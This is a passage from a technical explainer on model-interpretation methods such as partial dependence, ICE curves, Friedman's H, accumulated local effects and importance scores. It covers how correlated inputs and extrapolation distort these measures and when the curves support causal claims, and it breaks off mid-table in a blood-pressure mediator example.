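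*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that there is also no agreed threshold for a strong interaction. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024), no statistical test for H works with every kind of model, because the usual procedure requires refitting the model without the interaction. The number of predictions for each pair of inputs grows with the square of the number of cases, so analysts often need to use a small sample to save time, but the 2024 paper warns that this can make the estimates unstable.

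### Why H missed the true pair in 2018

Greenwell and colleagues compared G and H on simulated data from Friedman's formula, in which five of the ten inputs matter and only x₁ and x₂ interact. They fitted a boosted tree model and calculated H with the same software package. To their surprise, H was highest for the pairs (x₈, x₉) and (x₇, x₁₀), although none of these inputs appears in the formula. G was highest for x₁ and x₂, the correct pair.

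Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) explain how this can happen in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*. If neither input in a pair has much effect, their joint function is almost flat and the denominator of H² is close to zero. Even tiny fluctuations in the numerator can then produce a high H².

In the previous section's example, V₁ and V₂ are 4.70 each and V₁₂ is 1.79, so the exact value of H² for the true pair is only 0.16. Suppose a fitted model has picked up a little noise from x₈ and x₉, with variances of 0.0001 for each input alone and 0.0008 for their interaction. H² for this pair is then 0.8. H therefore ranks the false interaction above the real one, even though the false one has a standard deviation of only 0.03, compared with 1.34 for the real one.

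A second possible cause, according to Inglis and colleagues, is that some machine-learning methods pull the single-input curves towards the mean. The two curves then don't add up to the joint function, and H counts the difference as an interaction.

One recommended remedy is unnormalised H, which avoids the small denominator and would give 1.34 for the true pair and 0.03 for the false one. The *h2_pairwise* page suggests the same measure for comparing pairs and warns that H² can be high for a negligible interaction if both main effects are weak. Another remedy is to calculate H only for inputs already known to be important. In the software H2O, *FriedmanPopescusH* returns no number if weak main effects and rounding errors spoil the calculation.

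The 2018 result is therefore evidence against ranking all pairs by H, but not against comparing joint and single-input functions. It also does not show that G is generally better. Seldon's *Feature importance and feature interaction based on partial dependece variance* repeated the test of G with a neural network, and x₁ and x₂ scored about ten times as high as any other pair. But G works well for this formula because the size of x₁'s effect changes a lot with x₂. G would not detect an interaction that only reversed the direction of the effect, as in the function [x₁ × x₂ > 0].

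### Finding groups with similar curves

Herbinger and colleagues use ICE curves in another way, which also identifies the inputs responsible for an interaction. Their method, REPID, subtracts the mean from each ICE curve, then uses a decision tree to split the cases by their other inputs into groups whose curves have similar shapes. Each split is the one that most reduces the differences between the curves within the groups. REPID then draws a separate partial dependence curve for each group.

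The demonstration used a random forest trained on 500 simulated cases. In the formula that generated the data, x₂ has a slope of −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on x₁ and x₃. The program first split the cases by x₃ and then split both groups by x₁, which produced four curves. These splits removed 97.5% of the variation between the shapes of the ICE curves. Splitting by x₃ accounted for 83.5 percentage points and splitting by x₁ for 14, consistent with the formula, where x₃ has the stronger interaction with x₂.

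For a random forest that predicts survival on the Titanic, the average curve for age falls until about 20 and then flattens, but this pattern doesn't hold for every group of passengers. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival drops steeply between birth and the twenties, while for women who paid a high fare or travelled in the upper or middle class, it stays high at every age.

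The splits removed 64% of the variation in shape, so considerable differences remain within the groups. Small changes in the data can also change the tree, although Herbinger and colleagues found stable interaction scores across repeated simulations.

### Adding a total-effect measure

The standard-deviation index remains valid as a measure of main effects even when effects cancel. In the cancellation example, knowing only x₂ doesn't help predict the output, because the sign of x₃ determines whether a high x₂ raises or lowers it. An index of zero therefore correctly describes what x₂ contributes on its own. But x₂ can't be ignored, because fixing it at 0 would reduce the model to 0.2x₁ and remove 99.8% of the output's variance.

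Analysts can avoid this mistake by reporting a total-effect measure next to the index. The square root of the mean variance of the ICE curves is a natural choice because it has the same units as the index. The table gives both measures for the cancellation example and for Friedman's formula without the noise.

| Input | Standard-deviation index | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation example, x₁ | 0.12 | 0.12 |
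| Cancellation example, x₂ | 0 | 2.89 |
| Cancellation example, x₃ | 0 | 2.89 |
| Friedman's formula, x₁ | 2.17 | 2.55 |
| Friedman's formula, x₄ | 2.89 | 2.89 |

For independent inputs, the two numbers are equal only if the input does not interact with any other. An analyst who has kept the ICE curves can compute both the total effect and the ICE-based index without extra predictions.

The hstats package calculates a similar measure from partial dependence functions alone. Its documentation page *pd_importance* describes it as an experimental relative of the index by Greenwell and colleagues that also includes interactions. It compares the model with the joint partial dependence function of all inputs except x_j, written PD₋ⱼ here:

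mean of [f − PD₋ⱼ]² / mean of f²,

where both functions again have their means subtracted. If x_j has no effect, averaging over it changes nothing and the result is 0. For independent inputs, the difference f − PD₋ⱼ contains every functional ANOVA term that involves x_j, so the ratio equals the total Sobol' index. In the cancellation example, leaving out x₂ reduces the model to 0.2x₁, and the measure for x₂ is 0.998.

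## What goes wrong when inputs are correlated?

When inputs are strongly correlated, overwriting one of them creates many cases unlike any in the data. A model fitted to the data has to extrapolate to these cases, and its predictions can be almost arbitrary because it had no similar cases to learn from. The partial dependence curve averages these predictions in with the rest. It still describes the fitted model correctly, as it did in the linear example with correlated inputs, but part of its shape may come from how the model happened to be fitted and not from any pattern in the data.

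### Combinations that never occur

*TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, uses age and tenure (years with the same employer) as an example. To find the average predicted wage at 30 years of tenure, an analyst assigns that tenure to every worker, including those aged 22.

Grömping separates two objections to such combinations. Some are impossible, like a six-year-old who is 193 cm tall, so nobody needs a prediction for them. Others are plausible but missing from the training data, so the model may predict badly for them. She considers the second problem more important.

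Apley and Zhu demonstrate the problem with the 200 cases mentioned earlier, in which x₂ is nearly equal to x₁. Both inputs lie between about 0 and 1, and they differ by less than 0.14 in about 95% of cases. But after an analyst sets x₁ to 0.3 in every case, the inputs differ by more than 0.14 in about 70% of cases.

In one test, Apley and Zhu fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves to data where the outcome was exactly x₁ + x₂². The partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high around x₁ = 0.2. Most of the altered cases there combined a low x₁ with a higher x₂. The data had no cases in that region, so the tree reused the prediction of whichever leaf extended into it. For the same reason, the curve for x₂ was too low at small values of x₂.

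In another test, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and fitted neural networks to 50 simulated data sets. The networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance in cross-validation, about as much as the noise allows. But many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of much use. Cross-validation can't detect this problem, because the held-out cases come from the same narrow strip as the training cases.

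### The effect on the index

The standard-deviation index is calculated from the curve, so it inherits these errors. Suppose one model has learned the correct formula, x₁ + x₂², and another has learned

x₁ + x₂² − 2(x₁ − x₂)³.

The inputs are nearly equal in the actual cases, so the extra term typically changes the prediction for a case by less than 0.003. We can't tell from 200 cases with a noise level of 0.1 which model is right. But the term is large away from the data. At x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9, for example, the models predict 0.91 and 1.93.

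The table gives the exact indices if each input is uniform between 0 and 1.

| Model | Index for x₁ | Index for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂² | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| x₁ + x₂² − 2(x₁ − x₂)³ | 0.07 | 0.53 |

In one model the two inputs are about equally important, while in the other model x₂ is more than seven times as important. Each index is correct for its own model, but the data give no reason to prefer one model to the other. The ICE-based index and the total effect have the same weakness, because ICE curves pass through the same empty regions.

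### How accumulated local effects work

Apley and Zhu's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), changes the studied input only slightly in each case, so that the altered cases stay close to the data. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) presents it as a way to estimate effects when inputs are correlated. The calculation has five steps:

1. Divide the range of the studied input into K bins, usually with about the same number of cases in each.
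2. For every case in a bin, make one prediction with the studied input at the bin's lower edge and one with it at the upper edge. Leave the other inputs unchanged and subtract the first prediction from the second.
3. Average these differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from left to right. The height of the curve at the upper edge of a bin is the sum up to and including that bin.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the cases.

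For a smooth model, the curve approximates

ALE(x_S) = ∫ E[f′(X_S, X_C) | X_S = z] dz − constant,

where f′ is the slope of the model with respect to the studied input, and the integral runs from the lowest value of that input up to x_S. The calculation itself uses differences instead of slopes, so it also works for trees.

For example, suppose the model is x₁ × x₂ and there are four cases, with (x₁, x₂) equal to (1, 1), (3, 3), (5, 5) and (7, 7). The bins for x₁ run from 0 to 4 and from 4 to 8.

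| Case | Prediction at lower edge | Prediction at upper edge | Difference | Average in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| (5, 5) | 20 | 40 | 20 | 24 |
| (7, 7) | 28 | 56 | 28 | 24 |

Before centring, the ALE curve has heights of 0, 8 and 32 at x₁ = 0, 4 and 8. It gets steeper because cases with a high x₁ also have a high x₂. The partial dependence curve is a straight line through 0, 16 and 32 because its slope is always the overall mean of x₂, which is 4. To centre the ALE curve, Apley and Zhu's formula assigns each case the height at the upper edge of its bin and subtracts the mean of these heights, which is 20. The centred curve runs through −20, −12 and 12.

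Like the conditional mean curve, ALE averages over cases with similar values of the studied input, but the subtraction in step 2 removes the influence of the other inputs. If the model is x₁ + x₂², both predictions for a case contain the same x₂², so subtracting them leaves only the change in x₁. ALE therefore recovers g, up to a constant, whenever the model is a sum g(x_S) + h(x_C).

ALE also needs fewer predictions than partial dependence. One curve takes 2n predictions, regardless of the number of bins, compared with K × n for partial dependence. Apley and Zhu tested both on a boosted tree model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. With 30,162 cases, an ALE curve took about 9 seconds and a partial dependence curve about 9 minutes. The two methods gave nearly identical curves, so partial dependence doesn't always go wrong on real data.

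### The costs of ALE

The ALE curve depends on the choice of bins. Narrow bins contain few cases, so their averages are noisy, and the errors accumulate from left to right. Wide bins shift cases further from their actual values, which brings back some of the extrapolation. Bins with equal numbers of cases are widest where data are scarce. Apley and Zhu used 500 bins for the census data, or about 60 cases per bin. Grömping adds that ALE requires an order for the categories of a categorical input, because it accumulates effects from left to right.

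When the studied input has interactions and is strongly correlated with other inputs, the curve also describes only local changes. In the four-case example, it rises by 8 between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 4, which is the average change for the two cases in that bin. For the other two cases, moving x₁ from 0 to 4 would raise the prediction by 20 and 28. Each stretch of the curve describes different cases, so the curve doesn't show what would happen if x₁ changed from one end of its range to the other.

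ALE curves can also change with the correlation between inputs when the model stays the same. In Grömping's example of a linear model with an interaction, described earlier, the partial dependence on x₂ is a line with a slope of 0.5 whatever the correlation. The ALE curve is −1.3x₂ + 0.018x₂² plus a constant if the correlation is 0.9, and 2.3x₂ − 0.018x₂² plus a constant if it is −0.9. Both curves have a slope of 0.5 at the mean of x₂, but the slope increases with x₂ in the first and decreases in the second. Extrapolation doesn't cause this difference, because Grömping used the exact formula.

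### Measuring importance with ALE

Zhu and Apley (2025) later derived importance scores from ALE in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*. They measure an input's main effect by the variance of its ALE curve over the cases. The square root of this variance is the ALE counterpart of the standard-deviation index.

A total effect is harder to measure because it must also include variation between cases. Every case has a complete ICE curve with partial dependence, but only one short segment, in its own bin, with ALE. Zhu and Apley therefore join segments from different cases into paths that cross the whole range, with one segment per bin. They shift every path to be zero at the same point, usually near the input's mean, and take the variance over all the points on all the paths.

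The result depends on which segments each path joins. One version joins the smallest difference in each bin, then the second smallest, and so on. This exaggerates the importance of inputs in models with jagged predictions, such as random forests, because it collects all the accidental low values in one path and all the high ones in another. The other version joins segments from cases whose other inputs are similar. It repeatedly splits the cases in every bin at the median of one of these inputs, choosing the one that best separates large differences from small ones. The accidental highs and lows then tend to cancel along each path.

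Zhu and Apley designed these scores to have seven properties that they want in any importance measure, although they acknowledge that some are debatable:

- The computing time is reasonable.
- The method doesn't extrapolate.
- An input that the model doesn't use scores zero.
- The total effect is at least as large as the main effect, and they are equal only if the input has no interactions.
- If the model is a sum g(x_S) + h(x_C), the score depends only on g.
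- The method doesn't require fitting any further models.
- The method doesn't require a model of the inputs' joint distribution.

The frequency-weighted standard-deviation index, together with the total effect from the ICE curves, has all of these except the second and, for slow models, the first. The main reason to replace the index is therefore to avoid extrapolation.

Conditional averaging also avoids extrapolation, but it violates other properties. In a linear model whose two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the numerator of the conditional total Sobol' index is 19% of its value for independent inputs. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) points out that for x₁ + x₂ both total indices fall to zero if the inputs are perfectly correlated, because each input is redundant once the other is known.

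Cho and Joseph also show that Shapley effects, which divide the output variance among the inputs, can assign too large a share to a nearly irrelevant input. In the model x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, where x₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, the Shapley effect of x₃ is 20%. An alternative rule that divides the variance in proportion to the inputs' own contributions assigns x₃ only 0.00005%. Their method first selects the relevant inputs and then applies this rule.

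### Comparisons with permutation and Shapley scores

Zhu and Apley compared their scores with two common alternatives. Permutation importance measures how much shuffling one input's values among the cases increases a model's prediction error. The Shapley score is an input's average squared Shapley value, calculated with marginal averaging. Both evaluate the model at input combinations that may not occur in the data. For a model without interactions, the square root of the Shapley score equals the frequency-weighted standard-deviation index, so the results for that score are also informative about the index.

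One comparison fitted a neural network to 200 noisy cases of x₁ + x₂², again with nearly equal inputs. Zhu and Apley repeated it with 100 simulated data sets. The correct scores are about 0.29 for x₁ and 0.30 for x₂. The table gives the square roots of the scores, with standard deviations across the data sets in brackets.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | Scores with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE main effect | 0.288 (0.036) | 0.307 (0.031) | 0.202 and 0.379 |
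| Shapley | 0.301 (0.067) | 0.328 (0.132) | 0.689 and 0.005 |
| Permutation | 0.474 (0.130) | 0.513 (0.187) | 0.201 and 0.930 |

Permutation scores are larger by design, so only their ratio matters. All three measures are about right on average, but an analyst normally has only one data set. In the data set where the Shapley score did worst, x₂ appeared irrelevant, although the inputs are about equally important.

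The other comparison had 10,000 cases and four inputs, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₂ and x₃. In the formula that generated the data, x₁, x₂ and x₃ have equally large main effects, x₁ and x₂ also interact, and x₄ has no effect. A good measure of total effects should therefore rank x₁ and x₂ equally, above x₃. The table gives the scores for two of the three models that Zhu and Apley fitted. "ALE total" is the version that joins similar cases.

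| Input | ALE total, neural network | ALE total, random forest | Shapley, neural network | Shapley, random forest | Permutation, neural network | Permutation, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.63 | 1.69 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 2.31 | 2.29 |
| x₂ | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.34 | 1.05 | 2.32 | 1.87 |
| x₃ | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.13 | 1.37 | 1.58 | 2.01 |
| x₄ | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

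All the measures gave the correct ranking for the neural network. For the random forest, the Shapley score ranked x₃ first and the permutation score ranked x₃ above x₂. Both models explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation, but the forest predicted much worse on a test set with independent inputs, which required extrapolation. A larger data set made the scores more stable but did not correct them.

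Computing the ALE scores took at most about three seconds per input, compared with 10 seconds to a minute for permutation and 12 to 40 minutes for Shapley values. Zhu and Apley did not include the standard-deviation index in the comparison. They judged the scores by the fifth property above, which their own measures have by design. Someone who wants importance shares that add up to the output variance would need to judge the scores by a different property.

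### Rebuilding a model from its curves

Another way to test an explanation is to see if it can reproduce the model's predictions. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) do this in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They centre the curve for each input, read off its height at a case's own value, and add these heights to the model's average prediction. They compare this sum with the model's actual prediction on new cases using R², which is 1 if the two match perfectly, 0 if the sum does no better than the average prediction, and negative if it does worse.

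They prove that, if the inputs are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive approximation of the model, meaning that no other sum of one-input functions has a smaller mean squared error. The proof uses the functional ANOVA described earlier, whose interaction terms are uncorrelated with any function of a single input. An additive function therefore can't reproduce any part of the interactions, and it does best by matching the one-input terms, which are the centred partial dependence curves. It then misses only the share of the variance that comes from interactions.

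This fails when inputs are dependent, even without any extrapolation error. If the standard normal inputs in the earlier model x₁ × x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, the partial dependence curves are flat and reproduce none of the variance. But the inputs are usually nearly equal, so their product is close to the average of their squares. The additive function 0.497(x₁² + x₂²) plus a constant reproduces 98.9% of the variance, and the ALE curves, 0.45x₁² and 0.45x₂² plus constants, reproduce 98.0%.

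A low score doesn't prove that the curves are wrong. Each curve describes changes in one input on its own, so the curves needn't add up to the predictions when inputs move together.

### Refitting the curves

The theorem also implies that when inputs are independent, multiplying each curve by its own coefficient before adding the curves together can't improve the approximation. If fitting these coefficients improves it noticeably, the inputs are probably dependent. Selbæk and Hammer tested this on nine synthetic designs, each with 2,000 cases and eight inputs. They used gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, which here make smooth predictions based on similarity to training cases. The table gives the relative increase in R² from fitting the coefficients.

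| Correlation between inputs | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (range over five designs) | −0.1% to 0.3% | −4.1% to −1.5% | −0.3% to 0.3% | −0.4% to 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.60 | 4.8% | 4.1% | 18.0% | 7.2% |
| 0.85 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 59.0% | 38.0% |

The gains grow with the correlation, except that the random forest's gain falls slightly at the highest correlation. They differ too much between models to be a measure of how strong the dependence is. Poorly estimated curves can also produce a gain. Because the random forest's gains are negative when the inputs are independent, each kind of model needs its own baseline.

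At a correlation of 0.85, the original curves reproduced the tree-based models well (R² of about 0.9) but reproduced the neural network (0.54) and the support vector machine (0.62) poorly. Selbæk and Hammer suggest this is because smooth models can predict extreme values far from the data, while a tree can only output values it learned from the data. They did not test this explanation.

Zhu and Apley found the opposite pattern, with trees extrapolating worse than a neural network, but they compared the results with the true formula, whereas Selbæk and Hammer compared them with the model's own predictions. In a corner of the input space with no data, a tree's predictions may be moderate enough for the curves to add up well and still differ from the true formula.

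### Partial dependence, ALE and SHAP on real data

Selbæk and Hammer also scored the methods on 13 real data sets, with 20 random splits into training and test cases. SHAP gives each case its own Shapley values, so they turned these into curves by averaging the values of cases with similar inputs. The table gives the mean R² over the data sets and the four kinds of model.

| Curves | Added as they are | Added after refitting |
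|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |

Before refitting, SHAP outperformed partial dependence on 12 of the 13 data sets. The difference between ALE and partial dependence was too small to distinguish from chance. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that ALE benefits from avoiding extrapolation but does worse when there are interactions. SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence on all five synthetic designs with independent inputs, by 0.005 on average, as the theorem predicts.

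SHAP's advantage on dependent data may come partly from how Selbæk and Hammer built its curves. In the x₁ × x₂ example, averaging the Shapley values of cases with the same x₁ gives exactly the ALE curve, although the Shapley values use marginal averaging. They also averaged the model's predictions in the same way, without Shapley values, and refitted the resulting curves. These scored 0.781, below all three methods in the table, so averaging alone doesn't explain SHAP's result, but it may have contributed.

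Refitting reduces SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018. The refitted coefficients stretch or shrink each curve without changing its pattern of rises and falls, so most of the lead comes from the size of the curves. This is a problem for the standard-deviation index, which measures only size. The coefficients aren't corrected importance scores, though, because each can also absorb effects of correlated inputs.

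Selbæk and Hammer conclude that adding up the original curves lowers R² by only 1% to 2% at correlations typical of real data. Their results for real data don't support this, because refitting raised the score for partial dependence by about 15%. They also left out one data set because the partial dependence curves for its support vector machine did far worse than predicting the average. They acknowledge that this removed the clearest real example of the failure they were studying.

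The differences were smaller when they used the curves to predict actual outcomes in the classification data sets. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a negative one. The AUC was 0.917 for the original models, 0.895 for SHAP, 0.890 for partial dependence and 0.870 for ALE.

### Other ways to handle dependent inputs

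In 2007, Giles Hooker proposed a generalised functional ANOVA for dependent inputs. It chooses terms whose sum fits the model best where data are common, so predictions in empty regions get little or no weight. Each interaction term must be uncorrelated with the terms for its own inputs, but main effects may be correlated with each other. The model x₁ + x₂ therefore still splits into x₁ and x₂. For x₁ × x₂ with a correlation of 0.9, the main effects are 0.497x₁² and 0.497x₂² plus constants, and the interaction accounts for only 1.1% of the variance.

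Apley and Zhu consider this method cumbersome because the analyst has to solve for all the terms at once and estimate the joint density of the inputs, which is difficult when there are many inputs. Researchers are still looking for more practical decompositions. *NObSP* (2026), for example, separates the contributions of correlated inputs to a neural network's predictions without averaging over the marginal distribution.

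A simpler option is to draw separate partial dependence curves for subgroups, as REPID does to show interactions. Grömping's stratified plot groups cases by a second input that the analyst chooses. When the two inputs are nearly equal, an analyst could group cases with x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4 and draw their curve only from x₁ = 0.1 to 0.5, where such cases occur. This avoids most of the extrapolation. But each curve covers only part of the range and uses fewer cases, and the analyst has to know which input to group by.

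### When the marginal curve is right

Partial dependence is a good choice when inputs can vary independently. In a designed simulation, an engineer can run the model at any combination of settings and usually spreads the runs over the whole region. Low values of one input then appear with both low and high values of the others, so overwriting a column doesn't create unfamiliar cases. In their 2026 survey, Palar and colleagues recommend partial dependence and ICE curves for independent inputs and ALE for correlated ones.

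The marginal curve can also be the right target when inputs are correlated in the data but need not be in future decisions. Suppose the operators of a chemical plant have always opened one valve while closing another, and the two valves' effects on pressure nearly cancel. An engineer who plans to move the valves separately needs to know the effect of each one on its own. Zhu and Apley make a similar argument against measures that would assign low importance to both inputs in this situation. But the plant's records contain little information about moving one valve alone, so the engineer should check the model's predictions with an experiment.

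Extrapolation does no harm if the model has the right form. Apley and Zhu accept that a simple regression with the correct terms might predict reliably outside the data. In Grömping's simulations with a correctly specified linear model, the partial dependence curves were almost exactly right even at a correlation of −0.9. She warns, however, that strongly correlated inputs can make it hard to choose between linear models whose predictions differ considerably in regions without data. If the model is a fixed rule, such as a tax formula, its outputs for unusual combinations of inputs are part of the rule rather than estimates.

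A quick way to check a model learned from data is to compare its partial dependence and ALE curves. If they are nearly the same, as in the census example, extrapolation has probably not distorted the partial dependence curve much. If they differ, the cause may be extrapolation or an interaction between correlated inputs. To find out which, the analyst can fit several kinds of model that predict about equally well. If their ALE curves agree but their partial dependence curves don't, the models probably differ mainly where there are no data.

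## Does the curve describe the model, the data or a cause?

Suppose a model predicts blood pressure from exercise, weight and age, and its partial dependence on exercise slopes downwards. Readers might take this as evidence for three different claims:

- **The model:** its average prediction falls when a program raises the exercise figure in every case.
- **The data:** in the population behind the data, people who exercise more tend to have lower blood pressure than people of the same weight and age who exercise less.
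- **A cause:** people's blood pressure would fall if they exercised more.

Apart from sampling error, the curve always supports the claim about the model. The claims about the data and about a cause need further conditions, which are easy to overlook. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* goes straight from defining the plot to the relationship between the input and the outcome. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) says the plot has a "clear and causal interpretation" because it shows how the prediction changes with an input. But changing a value in a table changes only the model's prediction, not the real outcome, such as a patient's blood pressure.

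The plot is an incomplete description even of the model, and *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that people can deliberately make such plots misleading.

### Errors in a curve about the world

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, define what the curve would have to match to be right about the data. Their target is the partial dependence function of the true function, which gives the expected outcome for every combination of inputs. Nobody knows this function outside simulations, but the definition makes it possible to list what separates an estimated curve from the true one:

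- **Bias** is the gap between the true curve and the average curve that the same fitting method would produce over many training samples. A linear regression fitted to a curved relationship has this problem however large the samples are.
- **Variance from refitting** measures how much the curve changes from one training sample to the next.
- **Monte Carlo error** is the sampling error, described earlier, from averaging over a limited number of cases.

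The mean squared error at any point on the curve is the squared bias plus the variances from the other two sources. If a method's predictions are right on average for every combination of inputs, its partial dependence curves are also right on average, because each point is a mean of predictions.

Bias can be by far the largest part of a curve's error. In one simulation by Heiß and colleagues, the true function was x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, and the two inputs had a correlation of 0.9. They fitted well-tuned boosted trees to 1,000 cases and averaged the predictions over another 250. The curve for x₁ had a mean squared error of 0.301, of which 0.289 was squared bias. With eight times as many cases, the error was still 0.180, almost all of it from bias. A model made of smooth curves and pairwise interactions, which could represent the true function, had an error of 0.009 with the smaller sample.

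Strong correlation makes this a hard case for trees, but *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) also found that bias was the largest part of the error in a simulation with uncorrelated inputs and 50,000 cases. The curves for weak inputs were further from the truth than those for strong ones.

If the average includes impossible combinations, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years at the same employer, the curve still describes the model, but there is no true real-world curve for it to estimate.

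### Intervals from refitted models

A confidence interval based on the earlier standard-error formula covers only the Monte Carlo error. It can be very narrow even if a new training sample would have produced a very different curve. Molnar and colleagues therefore propose a wider interval that also reflects refitting:

1. Draw about 15 random training sets from the data, each with 63% of the cases.
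2. Fit a model to each training set and compute its curve on the remaining cases.
3. Average the m curves, where m is the number of refits.
4. At each grid value, calculate the sample variance s² of the m heights.
5. The 95% interval is the average height ± t × √((1/m + c) × s²), where t comes from the t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom and c is the number of held-out cases divided by the number of training cases.

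Without c, this would be the usual interval for the mean of independent measurements. But the training sets overlap, so the 15 curves are more alike than curves from 15 new samples would be. The correction c roughly compensates for this.

For example, suppose the 15 heights at some grid value have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 2. Here t is 2.14 and c is 0.37/0.63, or about 0.58. The interval is 40 ± 1.1 without the correction and 40 ± 3.5 with it.

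Molnar and colleagues tested the intervals on one linear and one non-linear formula, with 100 or 1,000 cases and 10,000 repetitions. They drew the training sets either as above or by bootstrapping, which picks cases at random with replacement. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained their target.

| Model | Bootstrap, uncorrected | Bootstrap, corrected | 63% subsamples, uncorrected | 63% subsamples, corrected |
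|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 41–43% | 89–90% | 33–36% | 80–84% |
| Random forest | 38–39% | 86–87% | 35–36% | 83–84% |
| Single tree | 54–59% | 96–98% | 47–51% | 91–95% |

When every refit used entirely new data, coverage was 95% without any correction. Extra refits can't replace new data, because going beyond about 20 barely narrowed the intervals and made coverage worse.

The target in this table is the average curve over all possible training samples, not the true curve. A linear model fitted to the non-linear formula can therefore score 90% even if its intervals surround the wrong line. The intervals don't account for bias, which made up nearly all of the error for the boosted trees above.

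A second simulation used the true curve as the target. The formula was linear, so a linear regression had no bias, and the corrected intervals covered the truth 95% of the time. Intervals from the regression's own standard errors covered it only about 35% of the time because they ignored the Monte Carlo error. This low coverage matters less for someone interested in the curve's shape, because Monte Carlo error only moves a linear model's curve up or down.

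Molnar and colleagues also applied the method to heart disease data on 918 people, using the conditional mean curve for age. The curve from one random forest had a small bump for people in their fifties. After 15 refits the bump was smoother and the interval wider, so at least part of the bump was due to chance in the fitting. The predicted risk still rose with age.

### Why irrelevant inputs score above zero

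As mentioned earlier, noise can only push the index of an irrelevant input above zero. How far depends on how much the curve varies between training samples. Suppose the estimated curve is the true curve plus an error that averages zero over training samples at every grid value. The error is then uncorrelated with the true curve on average, so the variances add up:

mean of (estimated index)² = (true index)² + mean variance of the error along the curve.

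For an irrelevant input, the true index is zero and only the error term remains.

Simulations by Heiß and colleagues indicate the size of this effect. They fitted tuned boosted trees to 1,000 cases from Friedman's formula, with x₇ as an irrelevant input. The variance of the partial dependence curve for x₇ between repetitions was 0.0083, which corresponds to an index of about 0.09. Nearly all of this variance came from differences between the fitted models. With accumulated local effects the variance was 0.0154, for an index of about 0.12, so switching to that method doesn't solve the problem.

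An error of this size hardly matters for a strong input such as x₄, whose true index is 2.89. But an input with a true index of 0.10 would typically score about √(0.01 + 0.0083) = 0.14, not far above the 0.09 of an input with no effect. For a rough benchmark, an analyst can add a column of random numbers to the inputs, refit the model and use that column's score.

Refitting also helps, provided the analyst averages the curves before calculating the index. Suppose the true curve is flat and two fitted models give heights of 0.1, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, 0.2, −0.1. Each curve has an index of 0.17, so the average index is also 0.17, but the average curve is flat and has the correct index of zero.

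Bias can instead lower the index. The lasso, for example, shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero, so an input with a weak but real effect can score exactly zero. This is one reason Greenwell and colleagues call it crucial to tune the model well before calculating the index.

### When the curve shows a causal effect

A curve that matches the true function still describes only what tends to go together in the population. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, explain when it also shows what would happen after a change. They noticed that the formula for partial dependence is the same as the back-door adjustment formula, which Judea Pearl published in 1993:

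E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = ∫ E[Y | x_S, x_C] dP(x_C).

Y is the outcome, and "do" stands for an intervention that sets the studied input to x_S for everyone, as opposed to merely observing people who have that value. If the model has learned the expected outcome E[Y | x_S, x_C], the right-hand side is its partial dependence function. The equation holds under two conditions:

- The complementary inputs block all confounding, which means they account for every common cause of the studied input and the outcome.
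- None of the complementary inputs is a consequence of the studied input.

Age is a confounder if younger people exercise more and also have lower blood pressure for other reasons. Comparing people of the same age removes the influence of age, and averaging these comparisons over the ages in the whole population gives the effect of exercise on blood pressure in that population. If the data don't include both people who exercise a lot and people who exercise little at each age, the model has to extrapolate.

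The direction of cause also matters. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how long they studied. The curve for grades rises, but giving a student extra points doesn't change how long they studied.

Adding inputs can make a model more misleading about causes. Suppose health-conscious people exercise more and also go for check-ups, while people with a hereditary heart condition go for check-ups because of it. Among people who go, those who aren't health-conscious are more likely to have the condition. If a model includes check-ups but not health-consciousness or the hereditary condition, it can link low exercise to heart disease even if exercise has no effect.

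The data alone usually can't show whether the two conditions hold. Zhao and Hastie call for a model that predicts well, knowledge of what causes what, and suitable plots. They say that none of this should replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### An example with a mediator

A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. Suppose a lottery assigns people to 0, 2 or 4 hours of exercise a week, in equal numbers. Each hour lowers their weight by 2 kg, so the three groups weigh 90, 86 and 82 kg on average. Their blood pressure is

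50 + weight − 0.5 × hours,

and the model has learned this formula exactly.

The participants weigh 86 kg on average. Computing the partial dependence on exercise overwrites each person's hours but leaves their weight unchanged, so the result is 50 + 86 − 0.5 × hours. In reality, a change in exercise would also change their weight.

| Hours of exercise | Partial dependence | Average blood pressure if everyone exercised this much |
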